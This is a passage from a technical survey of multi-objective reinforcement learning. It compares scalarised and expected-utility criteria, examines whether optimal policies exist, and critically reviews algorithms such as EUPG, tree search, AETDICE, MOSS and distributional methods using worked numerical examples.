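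| Same as the first | (8, 0) or (0, 8) | (4, 4) | **4** | 0 |

Under SER the coin toss is as good as a memory. Rodriguez-Soto shows that this is true in general for finite tasks with discounting. For any policy with memory and any given starting state, there is a stationary policy with the same mean return vector. A stationary policy is one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. (The lemma claims that one stationary policy can match the original from every starting state at once. That is too strong, since a policy with memory can act differently depending on where it started, but the results below need only one starting state.)

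Mertens and colleagues write that when utility is non-linear, the state must include the accrued reward under both criteria. Under SER this applies mainly when the agent may not randomise, for example because a clinic refuses to choose treatments at random. The table shows that an agent that can neither randomise nor remember has an SER of 2, whereas one with a memory can use the randomness of the first reward instead of randomising its own choices.

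Under ESR, an agent with an augmented state never needs to randomise, because randomising between actions or policies is never worth more than choosing the best of them. So if an optimal policy exists, a deterministic one does too. This argument depends on the memory that the augmented state provides. In the task where the agent visits one state twice, a coin toss raised the ESR of an agent without memory from 0 to 2, but only because the agent sometimes took different actions on the two visits, which an agent with memory could do every time.

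### Which policies to search

Under SER, an agent only needs to search stationary policies, as long as it can randomise. There are infinitely many of these policies, but each one's mean return vector is a mixture of the mean return vectors of finitely many deterministic policies. The agent can store the deterministic policies on the convex hull and work out the best mixture once the user's utility function is known.

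Under ESR the agent should search the deterministic policies that depend on the augmented state, and also on the step number if there is discounting. If the task has a fixed number of steps and finitely many states, actions and rewards, there are finitely many such policies, so the previous section's results for finite lists apply. But the list must include the policies that use the accrued reward.

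The two-step task has four deterministic policies of this kind, two of which ignore the first reward. For a user who wants the smaller of the two scores to be as high as possible, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward. For a user who wants the highest sum of squares, it is to repeat the first reward, which gives a utility of 64. The policies that ignore the first reward give the first user an expected utility of 2 and the second user 48, so an agent that learned only their return distributions would still lack the best policy for either user. The other two policies both have a mean return of (4, 4), so comparing means can't help the users choose between them.

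An augmented state can also let one policy serve many users. Ávila Pires and colleagues allow the agent to begin a run with a nonzero stock. Suppose a patient needs a total of at least 5 for efficacy and 3 for comfort. If the stock starts at (−5, −3), the patient is satisfied when both components end at zero or above. Different requirements change the starting stock but not this final condition. A policy that is optimal at every augmented state therefore works for every pair of minimum requirements, and the designer doesn't have to know them in advance. The method doesn't extend to arbitrary utility functions, because a patient whose utility is the product of the two totals has a different objective at the end of the run.

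### Whether an optimal policy exists

The previous section assumed a finite list of policies, in which every user has a best one. With infinitely many policies, there may be no best one. Rodriguez-Soto gives an example for SER with a single step and two actions, which earn (1, 0) and (0, 1). The utility function is

u(x, y) = x/2 + y, plus 1 if x is greater than 0.

This function is strictly increasing. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, the mean return vector is (p, 1 − p), which is worth 2 − p/2 for any positive p. The value approaches 2 as p shrinks, but at p = 0 the bonus disappears and the value drops to 1, so no policy is optimal. In practice this matters little, since p = 0.01 gives 1.995. Under ESR, taking the first action every time is optimal in the same task, with a utility of 1.5.

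The jump in the utility function causes the problem. Rodriguez-Soto proves that if u is continuous, then for any given starting state there is a stationary policy that is optimal under SER. An optimal policy exists because the mean return vectors that the agent can achieve form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function always has a maximum on such a set.

Under ESR, a jump in the utility function doesn't prevent an optimal policy from existing in tasks of fixed length with finitely many states, actions and rewards, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies on the augmented state. It can do so if the run never ends. In Rodriguez-Soto's example, the agent stays in one state forever and chooses at each step between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1000), with γ = 0.1. Utility is the sum of the two discounted totals if both are positive, and a small negative number otherwise.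 The agent therefore has to choose (1, 0) at least once, but waiting another step to do so always increases utility, so no policy is optimal.

| Step at which the agent earns (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Utility** | 112.1 | 1,011.2 | 1,101.1 | about −0.001 |

The values approach 1,111.1, but no policy reaches it. Only the deterministic stationary policies have negative utility here, though Rodriguez-Soto dismisses all stationary policies for that reason. A stationary policy that takes the first action with probability 0.001 at every step will almost surely take it eventually, and its ESR is about 1,110. There is still no optimal policy, because a smaller positive probability always gives a higher ESR.

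Rodriguez-Soto states that, for continuous utility functions under ESR, some stationary policy is optimal among all policies, including those with memory. The theorem assumes that any return that can occur under some policy can also occur under a stationary one. Rodriguez-Soto conjectures this but does not prove it.

The example of Vamplew and Foale contradicts this theorem. Its utility is the smaller of the two scores, which is a continuous function. With γ = 0.9, a policy that remembers the first reward always ends with (4, 3.6) or (3.6, 4), so its ESR is 3.6, while every stationary policy has an ESR of 1.8. Proving the assumption would not make the theorem true, because the assumption already holds in this task, where a coin toss in the second step makes every possible return occur.

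If "can occur" means that returns arbitrarily close to the given one have a positive probability, the assumption is true in every finite task with discounting. A stationary policy that gives every action a positive probability can produce any finite sequence of events that another policy can produce, and discounting makes the rewards after a long enough sequence negligible. But ESR depends on how likely returns are as well as which ones can occur, so the assumption does not justify taking the maximum over stationary policies only, as the proof does.

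So an agent that searches only stationary policies on the original state can miss the optimum under ESR, even with a continuous utility function. The article's corollary that the DUS contains an optimal stationary policy for every continuous and strictly increasing utility function fails for the same reason. Elsewhere, the article predicts that ESR algorithms will have to look for non-stationary policies.

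An optimal policy still exists for finite tasks with discounting and finitely many possible rewards, as long as the policy may use the accrued reward and the step number. Rewards far in the future hardly change the discounted total, so they hardly change a continuous utility. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value W therefore loses no expected utility in the limit. Ávila Pires and colleagues leave the question open for discounted tasks in a wider class of problems, which allows infinite state spaces and goals other than expected utility.

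### Plans that look wrong halfway through

In single-objective problems, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it can reach. Rodriguez-Soto shows that this can fail when utility is non-linear. In one example, the agent first earns (1, 0) and then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4). Rewards are not discounted, and utility is x² + y². From the start, choosing (0, 6) gives a total of (1, 6), which is worth 37, and choosing (4, 4) gives (5, 4), which is worth 41, so the agent should plan to choose (4, 4). But if we count only the rewards from the second state onward, (0, 6) is worth 36 and (4, 4) is worth 32, so the agent should choose (0, 6). Rodriguez-Soto concludes that no policy is optimal in both states, and calls policies that seem optimal at first and suboptimal later "contradictory".

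The contradiction disappears if the policy can depend on the accrued reward.

| Accrued reward at the choice | Utility after (0, 6) | Utility after (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), from the first step | 37 | **41** |
| (0, 0), if the run begins here | **36** | 32 |

A single policy can be optimal in both rows by choosing (4, 4) in the first and (0, 6) in the second. The best choice differs because the utility function is convex. Four extra points on the first objective add 16 to the utility of an agent that has none and 24 to that of an agent that already has one. On the second objective, choosing (4, 4) instead of (0, 6) lowers utility by 20 in either case. Under ESR, evaluating the choice on future rewards alone ignores a point that the user has already received and still values.

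Rodriguez-Soto also asks which utility functions guarantee a single stationary policy that is optimal in every state. Under SER, any strictly increasing function of a weighted sum does, because it ranks mean return vectors in the same order as the weighted sum. Under ESR, Rodriguez-Soto can guarantee this only for weighted sums, up to an added constant, and gives a counterexample with a single objective. The same problem arises for the square-root user above, whose best choice depends on whether 16 points have already accrued.

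An agent with an augmented state has no such conflict under ESR, because the equation for W ranks the actions at every augmented state by the utility of the whole run. Under SER, remembering the accrued reward does not always remove the conflict. In the clinic example, half of the patients arrive in state A and half in state B, and choosing (4, 0) in A and (0, 4) in B gives a mean of (2, 2). If utility is the product, this is the best plan under SER, with a value of 4. But for a patient who arrives in A, the plan gives (4, 0), which has a utility of 0 for that patient alone, while the doctor's other option, (1, 1), has a utility of 1. Remembering the accrued reward does not help here because it is zero in both states.

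Under SER, the best action in A depends on what the doctor does in B, so no Bellman equation on the augmented state can solve the problem. According to Kim and colleagues, SER requires optimising the whole policy at once instead of evaluating each action separately. For a clinic that cares about averages over many patients, the plan is still right when a patient arrives in A, because other patients will arrive in B.

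## Algorithms for a known utility function

An agent that knows the utility function before training needs only one number per policy, not a return distribution. But if the utility function changes, the agent must repeat some or all of its work.

### Scoring complete runs

In 2018 Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé published expected utility policy gradient (EUPG), which became the benchmark for ESR. A policy gradient method adjusts a neural network that outputs the probability of each action. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the steps:

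1. The agent completes a run with its current policy.
2. At each step t, it adds the accrued reward R⁻ to the reward still to come, R⁺, and applies the utility function to the sum.
3. It adjusts the network to reduce the loss −Σ u(R⁻ + R⁺) log π(a | s, R⁻, t), where the sum is over steps and π is the probability that the network gave to the chosen action.

R⁻ + R⁺ is the return vector of the whole run, so every action in the run gets the same score. Actions from runs with high utility become more likely. In the two-step task from the previous section, a run that earns (4, 0) and then (0, 4) has a utility of 4, so the agent becomes more likely to choose (0, 4) after (4, 0). A run that earns (4, 0) twice has a utility of 0 and doesn't change the action probabilities. The method never splits the utility into past and future parts, so it doesn't need the Bellman equation. But it needs many runs,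 because a single score can't be traced to particular actions.

Reymond and colleagues followed in 2023 with an actor-critic method, in which one part of the program chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (2025), Peng, Tian and Fain group it with other methods that use the accrued reward as an input. They write that these methods do well in experiments but offer no guarantee of how close they come to the best policy.

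### Tree search

An agent with a simulator can plan before each action. Hayes and colleagues adapt Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures, to non-linear utility functions. Their first version, NLU-MCTS, repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current situation, the program follows the tree downwards. At each decision it picks the action with the highest value of average utility + C√(ln N / n), where n counts how often it has tried the action and N how often it has reached the decision. The second term favours actions that it has rarely tried.
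2. When it reaches a decision with an untried action, it adds that action and one simulated result to the tree.
3. It completes the run with random actions.
4. It adds the accrued reward to the simulated rewards, applies the utility function, and updates the average utility of every action on the path.

When its time is up, the agent takes the action with the highest average utility.

The second version, distributional Monte Carlo tree search (DMCTS), explores differently. For each action it keeps J pairs, each consisting of a total utility and a count. After each simulated run, the program tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to add the result to it. To choose an action during planning, it draws one pair at random for each action and follows the action whose pair has the highest average. If an action has few results, its pairs differ widely, so the program sometimes tries it even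 if its overall average is low. In a randomly generated task with 20 states, J = 1 and J = 2 explored too little, J = 10 did much better, and raising J above 100 brought no further gain.

Hayes and colleagues tested both versions on Fishwood, a task from the 2018 paper. For 13 steps, the agent either fishes, with a 25% chance of a catch, or gathers wood, with a 65% chance of finding a piece. Cooking a fish takes two pieces of wood, so the utility is

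min(fish, wood/2), with wood/2 rounded down.

An agent with two pieces of wood, no fish and five steps left should therefore go fishing. DMCTS scored highest, followed by NLU-MCTS and then EUPG. C51, a single-objective algorithm that learns a return distribution, came last. This is weak evidence about return distributions, because Hayes and colleagues applied the utility function to each step's reward. No step yields both fish and wood, so C51's reward was always zero.

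The other multi-objective test simulated a power grid over 24 hours. The agent controls one generator and tries to keep cost, emissions and violations of operating limits low, while a storm makes wind power unpredictable from hour 16. Utility is the product of the objectives' scores.

| Algorithm | Average utility (× 10²¹) |
|---|---|
| DMCTS | −1.54 |
| EUPG | −1.75 |
| NLU-MCTS | −1.80 |

The abstract states that both tree searches outperform the earlier state of the art, but here NLU-MCTS learned faster than EUPG and ended slightly below it. The scale of the utilities may be the reason. Hayes and colleagues set C to √2, which suits utilities between 0 and 1. If the average utilities are around −10²¹, the exploration term is far too small to affect the choice. DMCTS doesn't have this problem because the spread of its pairs grows with the utilities. The comparison therefore doesn't establish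 that DMCTS explores better than a well-tuned NLU-MCTS would.

Hayes and colleagues also ran DMCTS on Fishwood with four other utility functions and conclude that it learns a good policy for each. But they scaled each curve so that 1 is the highest utility DMCTS itself reached, so the curves can show that learning stabilises but not how close the result is to the highest possible utility.

### A guarantee for smooth utility functions

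Fan, Peng and colleagues noted in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that finding the exact optimum is intractable for Nash social welfare, a utility function based on the product of the returns. They left open how closely an efficient algorithm could approximate it. Peng and colleagues answer this for ESR with a fixed number of objectives, giving what is, to their knowledge, the first such approximation guarantee.

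Their planning algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration, plans over the augmented state, working backwards from the last step. To limit the number of augmented states, it rounds each component of the accrued reward down to a multiple of a small number α. It uses the utility function only to assign a value to each rounded total at the end of the run.

The rounding determines both the error and the running time. Suppose a run has T steps and d objectives, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. Each rounding lowers each total by less than α, so after T steps the errors add up to less than dTα over all objectives. Suppose also that the utility function is smooth enough that errors adding up to less than δ change utility by less than ε. If α = δ/(dT), the resulting policy's ESR is then less than ε below the optimum for any increasing utility function. The table of values has about T/α = dT²/δ levels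 per objective. For every entry, the algorithm compares |A| actions with up to |S| next states each, so the running time is roughly proportional to

|S|² · |A| · T · (dT²/δ)^d.

The running time grows polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps, but exponentially with the number of objectives. If utility is the smallest of the objectives' totals, for example, we can take δ = ε. With ten steps and ε = 0.5, two objectives require 400 levels each, or about 160,000 combinations for every state and step. Three objectives require 600 levels each, or about 216 million.

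The guarantee does not cover a user with a strict minimum, because a tiny rounding error can turn a success into a failure. The algorithm still runs for such a user, and it makes no rounding errors if every reward is a multiple of α and there is no discounting. The analysis also assumes that the state and action determine the reward, so only transitions are random. A designer can handle random rewards by including the reward in the next state.

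When the transition probabilities are unknown, a second algorithm, Reward-Aware Explore or Exploit, learns them by exploring. It periodically runs the planning algorithm on the part of the environment it has explored thoroughly. In their experiments, Peng and colleagues report a substantial gap between their computed policies and those of other methods.

### Learning from recorded runs

Offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed dataset, which is useful when, for example, a clinic has records of past patients but no simulator and no permission to experiment. According to Kim and colleagues, who published the AETDICE algorithm in June 2026, earlier offline methods handled linear utility and SER but not ESR.

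AETDICE covers both ESR and SER with one objective, h(E[f(G)]). The inner function f applies to the return vector of each run, and the outer function h applies to the expectation. Under ESR, f is the utility function and h is the identity. Under SER, h is the utility function and f is the identity. The designer can also combine the two by applying h to the expectations of several inner utilities. The inner functions need only be smooth, but h must be concave, so the method doesn't cover SER with a non-concave utility such as the sum of squares.

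The algorithm has four steps:

1. It adds the accrued reward and the step number to every recorded state.
2. It replaces each reward with the change in f that the reward causes.
3. It works out how often the best policy would take each recorded action in each augmented state, compared with the data. This ratio is w = max(0, 1 + e/β), where e is the estimated advantage of the action and β sets the penalty for departing from the data.
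4. It trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighted by w.

For example, if β = 0.01, an action with an advantage of 0.02 gets a weight of 3 and one with an advantage of −0.02 gets a weight of 0. The function h sets how much each inner utility counts towards the advantages, and the algorithm learns these inner-utility weights together with everything else. The algorithm can therefore optimise a policy as a whole, as SER requires.

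Kim and colleagues compared the two criteria in a simulation where a taxi has 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid. Utility depends on the logarithms of the two returns.

| Policy trained for | Score under ESR | Score under SER |
|---|---|---|
| ESR | **1.197** | 1.130 |
| SER | 0.110 | **1.804** |

Scores are comparable only within a column, because the formula adds a different constant for each criterion. The ESR policy served both groups in every run, while the SER policy served only one group per run and varied which one.

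For ESR alone, AETDICE has no clear advantage over simpler methods. Kim and colleagues also trained IQL, an existing single-objective offline algorithm, on the rewards from step 2. In a maze with three goals, IQL reached an ESR of 7.20 and AETDICE reached 6.79. With two goals, IQL reached 6.56 and AETDICE reached 6.67.

AETDICE is more useful when both functions are non-linear. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot could move in two directions. The inner utilities were exponential, which favours runs that go far in one direction, and the outer function added the logarithms of the two expected utilities, which favours balance between the directions. AETDICE scored 13.69 and the best alternative scored 13.05, so the product of the two expected utilities was about 1.9 times as high with AETDICE. With AETDICE, the robot moved in one direction per run and used both directions across runs.

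The data must cover enough combinations of state, accrued reward and step. Kim and colleagues measured this on a 5 × 5 grid with runs of five steps, using data from a randomly moving agent. With three objectives, 30 runs covered 32% of the reachable combinations, and the learned policy closed 68% of the gap between random behaviour and the optimum. With 100 runs, coverage was 61% and the policy closed 81% of the gap.

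Copying recorded transitions to other accrued rewards helps, since the accrued reward doesn't affect how the environment behaves. With 100 runs, this raised both coverage, to 95%, and the share of the gap closed, to 92%. Copying can't fill in states that are missing from the data. For example, a clinic that has never given the strong drug to older patients can't learn from its records how they would respond.

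### Why SER is difficult in random environments

SER depends only on mean returns, which are easier to estimate than distributions, but standard algorithms can still miss the best policy. Q-learning stores an estimate of the remaining return for each state and action, and picks the action with the best estimate. The multi-objective version stores a vector and uses the utility function to compare actions. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) studied how often this version finds the SER-optimal policy in a small task called Space Traders.

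A spaceship flies from planet A to planet B and back, and the agent chooses one of three ways to travel on each leg.

| | Success, A to B | Mean time, A to B | Success, B to A | Mean time, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Indirect** | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| **Direct** | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| **Teleport** | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The user wants the shortest mean time with an overall success rate of at least 88%. Of the nine deterministic policies, the best is to fly out directly and return indirectly, with a success rate of 90% and a mean time of 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5.

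Q-learning usually learns the reverse, indirect out and direct back, which takes 19.9. At planet B, the direct route back succeeds 90% of the time and is faster than the indirect one, so the agent chooses it. Its estimates at B don't include missions that failed on the way out. If the agent also flew out directly, 10% of missions would fail before reaching B, and the overall success rate would be only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Since the agent always returns directly, only the indirect route out keeps the overall rate above 88%.

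Ding and colleagues tried several remedies. They ran each variant 20 times for 20,000 episodes, first with a constant learning rate and then, in most cases, with one that fell gradually to zero.

| Variant | Optimal policy found, constant rate | Optimal policy found, falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty of −1 for failed missions | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
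| The same penalty, with an extra state on the direct route out | 0 of 20 | – |
| MOSS | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| MOSS, with the times of the two legs swapped | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Choosing a complete policy at the start | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The penalty lowers the expected accrued reward of an agent that flies out directly, so the estimates at B reflect the risk the agent has already taken. This effect depends on the layout of the task, and adding one state removed it.

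MOSS, the algorithm Ding and colleagues propose, estimates how often the agent reaches each state and what it earns in the runs that miss that state, then combines these figures with the usual estimates. But it also counts runs in which the agent was only exploring, so it underestimates how often the best policy reaches B. When Ding and colleagues swapped the times of the two legs, the best policy became indirect out and direct back, but MOSS still chose direct out and indirect back in every run with a falling learning rate.

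Choosing a complete policy at the start removes the problem of local decisions, but the number of policies grows too fast for this to be practical in larger tasks. With three actions, there are 9 deterministic policies for two states and 59,049 for ten.

That variant still failed six times with a constant learning rate, because its estimates were noisy. At Ding and colleagues' learning rate of 0.01, a running estimate of a 90% success rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The 88% threshold is only 2 points below 90%, so the best policy often appears to fail the requirement. A falling learning rate averages over more missions and removes most of this noise. It also makes an algorithm with the wrong estimates more consistent, as the first row of the table shows.

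Ding and colleagues looked only for deterministic policies, but an agent that randomises can do better than any of the nine. Suppose it teleports out 80% of the time, flies out indirectly the other 20%, and always returns indirectly. The success rate is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 100% = 88%, and the mean time is 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 22 = 11.2, compared with 14.5 for the best of the nine. Linear programming can find such mixtures when the transition probabilities are known, because the success rate and the mean time are both linear in how often the agent takes each action.

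For larger tasks, Ding and colleagues suggest policy gradient methods, which improve the policy as a whole. Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan (2022) had already proposed one in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Non-Linear Scalarization*. Their method learns a separate critic for each objective and uses the chain rule to calculate how a change in the policy affects SER. It multiplies the change's effect on each mean return by the slope of the utility function in that objective, then adds the results. A strict threshold provides no useful slope, because utility doesn't change as the success rate rises from 80% to 87%. A designer would first have to replace the threshold with a smooth curve.

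### What a new utility function costs

The methods differ in how much of their work remains useful when the user's preferences change.

| Method | Where the utility function enters | What it stores | What a new function requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUPG | Score of each complete run | Policy network | New runs and new training |
| NLU-MCTS and DMCTS | Score of each simulated run | Tree with utility totals and counts | New search in the same simulator |
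| Peng and colleagues | Value of each total at the end of a run | Transition model and table of values | New table, perhaps more exploration |
| AETDICE | Rewards calculated from the data, or the outer function | Recorded runs, value network and policy network | New training on the same data |
| Q-learning for SER | Every comparison of actions | Mean returns for each state and action | New training |

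A tree search could save the return vectors of its simulated runs and rescore them for a new user. But the saved vectors would be an estimate of the return distribution, and most would come from actions that scored well under the previous user's utility function.

Retraining is practical for a few users. A clinic with three groups of patients can train three policies. If patients may set any whole-number minimum from 1 to 10 for both efficacy and comfort, there are 100 possible pairs. Kim and colleagues trained each policy for a million steps in their larger experiments, so training one for every pair would take 100 million steps. Training only when a patient arrives avoids most of that work, but the patient has to wait and to state a utility function without having seen the alternatives.

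Unlike stored return distributions, recorded runs let the designer add an objective later. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot to maximise forward progress relative to effort. With a strong emphasis on saving effort, the robot crouched and fell in 21.3% of runs. Adding a third objective based on torso height and retraining the robot reduced falls to 1.7%. With less emphasis on saving effort, the same change reduced falls from 5.3% to 1.0% but lowered the efficiency score from 2.048 to 1.099.

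## How an agent learns a joint return distribution

The simplest way to estimate a policy's return distribution is to run the policy many times and record the return vectors. This requires complete runs of that policy, which a clinic with records of other treatments may not have. Most methods therefore learn from single steps, using a version of the Bellman equation for whole distributions.

### The distributional Bellman equation

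Let G(s) be the random return vector that a fixed policy collects from state s onwards. Then

G(s) ~ r + γG(s′),

where ~ means that both sides have the same distribution, r is the reward vector of the next step and s′ is the next state. Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation for mean return vectors. The reward and the next state have to come from the same step. In the clinic, a patient who responds to the strong drug gets a higher reward and also has better prospects, and drawing the two separately would lose that connection.

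Suppose a patient with a chronic illness is in state A or state B each month. A month in A gives a reward of (1, 0), a month in B gives (0, 1), and the next state is A or B with equal probability. Let γ = 0.5. The agent first estimates the return from both states as (0, 0), then repeatedly replaces its estimate for each state with the right-hand side of the equation. The outcomes in each cell are equally likely.

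| Updates | Return from A | Return from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (1.5, 0), (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1), (0, 1.5) |
| 3 | (1.75, 0), (1.5, 0.25), (1.25, 0.5), (1, 0.75) | (0.75, 1), (0.5, 1.25), (0.25, 1.5), (0, 1.75) |

For example, the second update for A adds (1, 0) to half of (1, 0) or half of (0, 1). In the limit, the first score from A is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and the second is always 2 minus the first. No finite list of outcomes describes this distribution exactly. The agent's list of outcomes doubles in length with every update and has more than 500 million entries after 30 updates, so the agent must approximate the distribution.

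### Why the updates converge, and what they leave open

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other. Suppose we have two different estimates of the return distributions. At each next state, pair the outcomes x and y of the two estimates in the way that minimises the average distance. Then apply the same reward and the same next state to both. The reward cancels:

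‖(r + γx) − (r + γy)‖ = γ‖x − y‖.

The largest distance over all states therefore shrinks by at least a factor of γ with each update, and the estimates converge to the true distributions from any bounded starting guess. Wiltzer and colleagues credit Zhang and colleagues (2021) with this result for vector rewards. In the example, the initial guess is 2 away from the truth if we measure distance by summing the differences in the two scores. The distance halves with each update and is about 0.002 after ten.

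If the agent introduces an approximation error of at most e after every update, the errors accumulate, but the total eventually stays below about e/(1 − γ), which is 10e for γ = 0.9 and 100e for γ = 0.99.

Everything above concerns evaluating one policy. To choose actions, the agent also needs a ranking of distributions, and users with different utility functions rank them differently. Even with a known utility function, the return distribution may not converge when the agent also chooses actions. Suppose one action gives (2, 0), another gives (0, 2) and the user values them equally. Tiny errors can make the agent switch back and forth between them, so that its expected utility stays the same but its return distribution keeps changing. If the policy depends on the accrued reward, s in the equation has to be the augmented state, so the agent has many more distributions to learn.

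### Grids, particles, generative models and embeddings

A grid fixes a set of possible return vectors in advance and stores a probability for each. The single-objective algorithm C51 is named after its 51 grid points. With 51 points per objective, the numbers are:

| Objectives | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 2,601 |
| 3 | 132,651 |
| 5 | 345,025,251 |

This is the cost for each state, or for each state and action if the agent stores those separately.

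A particle representation instead fixes the probabilities and adjusts the positions. Each of the m particles has probability 1/m. Ten particles can exactly represent the doctor's policy of switching non-responders, with one at (8, 5), four at (8, 2), three at (2, 5) and two at (2, 2). The agent stores only m vectors, whatever the number of objectives, but it can only represent probabilities that are multiples of 1/m.

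A generative model is a neural network that turns random noise into sample return vectors. It has no fixed resolution, since the agent can always draw more samples, but the quality of the samples depends on how well the network is trained.

A kernel embedding represents the return distribution as a function instead of a list of outcomes. For any vector, the function gives the average similarity between that vector and the policy's returns, as measured by a kernel. Recovering probabilities from the function takes extra computation.

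### Projections that fail with several objectives

After each update, the agent has to fit the result back into its chosen representation. This step is called a projection. Wiltzer and colleagues provide the first practical algorithms for vector returns with proofs of convergence, for tasks small enough to store a distribution for every state. They measure error by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between two kernel embeddings. With the kernel based on ordinary distance,

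MMD² = E‖X − Y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖ − ½E‖Y − Y′‖,

where X′ and Y′ are independent copies of X and Y.

Moving particles to the best positions is unreliable even with one objective. Suppose the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the agent has a single particle. Every position between 0 and 1 is then equally good. The best position is 0 if the probability of a 1 is 49%, and 1 if it is 51%. The MMD between those two return distributions is only 0.02, but projection increases it to 1. An update doesn't shrink distances enough to offset this increase, so the convergence proof fails. Finding the best positions for many particles can also be intractable.

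Choosing the particles at random fixes this. For each new particle, the agent draws a next state, draws a particle from that state's return estimate, multiplies it by γ and adds the reward. With high probability, the error is at most proportional to √(d/m), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of objectives.

A grid behaves better. The closest set of probabilities is unique, a standard quadratic program finds it, and the projection never increases the MMD between two distributions. The updates therefore converge, and for rewards between 0 and R the error is at most

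d^(1/4) √R / [(1 − √γ) √(1 − γ) √(n − 2)],

where n is the number of points per objective. Halving this bound takes about four times as many points per objective, which means 16 times as many in total for two objectives and 64 times as many for three. With particles, four times as many are enough for any number of objectives.

These bounds are more useful for seeing how the error grows than for estimating its size. For two objectives, γ = 0.9, R = 1 and a 51 × 51 grid, the grid bound is about 10.5. But no two distributions of returns between 0 and 10 can have an MMD above 3.8, so the bound guarantees nothing here. Reducing it to 1 would take about 5,400 points per objective.

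An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities and learns from one observed step at a time has another problem. It projects each sampled outcome and then averages the results, when it should average first and then project. The order makes no difference with one objective, but it can with two, for example when the allowed points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the outcome is (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability.

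| | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Project each outcome, then average** | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| **Project the whole distribution** | 0.453 | 0.273 | 0.273 |

The cause is the rule that probabilities can't be negative. Without it, the best fit for (1, 1) would put a weight of −0.094 on (0, 0) and 0.547 on each of the other points, and averaging would then give the second row. Wiltzer and colleagues therefore drop the rule during learning and require only that the weights sum to 1. They prove that learning from single steps then converges with probability 1. Afterwards the agent can project the weights back onto valid probabilities, which makes the error bound slightly larger.

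In their experiments on 100 random tasks with two objectives, the grid method became much more accurate as the number of points grew. The usual particle method did well with few particles but hardly improved with more, apparently because particles got stuck in poor positions. With three objectives, the grid method could still be more accurate than the particle method, but it needed far more points. That test used randomly scattered points to avoid a full three-dimensional grid. The particle method here moves its particles gradually to reduce the MMD, and the guarantee for randomly drawn particles does not cover it.

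### Learning from recorded data with embeddings

*Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (Mohammadi, Zheng and Zhu, January 2026) applies kernel embeddings to recorded data with continuous states and actions. Its algorithm, KE-DRL, adjusts an embedding until the two sides of the distributional Bellman equation nearly agree. It also reweights the recorded steps to account for the difference between the policy that produced them and the policy being evaluated.

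They prove that the Wasserstein distance from the true return distribution is at most a constant times the remaining disagreement raised to the power

ρ = (k − 1)/(d + 2k),

where k is the highest moment of the returns with a known bound. With two objectives and k = 2, ρ is 1/6, so halving the bound requires a disagreement 64 times smaller. With three objectives it has to be 128 times smaller.

The theorem requires return distributions with smooth densities. That excludes the doctor's policy, which has four possible outcomes, and the chronic patient, whose returns lie on a line. It also applies only to probability distributions, but the fitted embedding can contain negative weights. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no overall error bound for the estimate the algorithm produces.

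The version they tested also averages rewards and future returns separately, which assumes that the relevant parts of each are uncorrelated given the current state and action. This would generally be false in the clinic, because a patient's response affects both the reward and the next state. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an alternative that keeps the two together but requires more computation.

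The simulation satisfies the assumption by design. It has three objectives, and each dataset contains 300 recorded runs of 50 steps. Across six combinations of recorded and evaluated policies, the root-mean-square error in the embedding's values was between 0.026 and 0.030. These values are average similarities, so the errors don't measure errors in probabilities or utilities.

The other test used Expedia hotel searches, with revenue per night and number of clicks as the objectives. Mohammadi and colleagues compared a policy aimed at revenue with one aimed at clicks. The estimated revenue distributions overlapped substantially, but the click policy was more likely to reach a discounted total of one or two clicks. Nobody knows the true distributions for these policies, so the test shows that the method runs on real data but not how accurate it is.

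### Comparing distributions one direction at a time

Calculating the exact Wasserstein distance between two sets of m particles takes time roughly proportional to m³ log m. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (Debes and Tuytelaars, May 2026) reduces the problem to one dimension. It projects both sets onto a random line, compares the projected values, and averages the results over many lines. In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance only requires sorting, so L lines take time proportional to L·m log m. With 1,000 particles and 100 lines, this is about 10,000 times faster, ignoring constant factors.

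The lines must include diagonal ones. Suppose one policy yields (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability, and another yields (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability. Their return distributions look the same when projected onto either axis, but differ when projected onto the diagonal, because the two scores add up to 1 under the first policy and to 0 or 2 under the second.

Debes and Tuytelaars prove that the exact updates still converge under the averaged distance if the underlying one-dimensional distance meets certain conditions and all objectives have the same discount factor. If a matrix replaces the discount factor, for example to discount objectives at different rates, this guarantee can fail. Using only the line with the largest difference restores the guarantee but creates a problem for learning from single steps.

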